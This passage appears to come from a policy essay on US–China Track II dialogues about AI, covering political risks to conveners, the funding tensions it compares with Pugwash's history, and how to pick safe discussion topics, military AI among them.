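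The six members named no convener of AI dialogues in their letter. Their main targets were campaigners against data centres and the network of Neville Roy Singham, a businessman who lives in China and funds left-wing groups. An undisclosed inquiry into a dialogue convener may exist, but these letters are not evidence of one.

Critics in either country could use a convener's statements against it. The London IDAIS statement asked governments to delay the release of some powerful models if necessary. An American politician who thinks his country is in a race with China could accuse the Forum of helping Chinese scientists slow American AI. A Chinese critic could accuse the Forum of trying to contain China, because the request singled out open-weight models.

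The funding problem is hard to fix because the Forum's American donors are a weakness in Beijing but probably protect it in Washington, where critics would use Chinese donations against it. Pugwash had similar trouble. Guest and colleagues report that some people avoided its ideas because they thought it too communist, and others because they thought it too anti-communist. Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

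A convener can reassure both governments by choosing topics carefully. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the 2023 guide, warned in *Topics for Track IIs* that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how advanced their country's systems were. It recommended safer subjects, including rules for testing models, lessons from national regulation, red lines for developers, and some technical methods for detecting when an AI system is behaving dangerously. A convener could publish such a list before each meeting and let both sides object to it.

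Conveners who keep to the safest topics may miss the most important ones. Guest and colleagues advised against spending much time on military uses of AI, because discussing them encourages people to think about who is winning. But Brookings and CISS have discussed military AI since 2019, and it is hard to see how they could have worked on preventing an accidental war without doing so.
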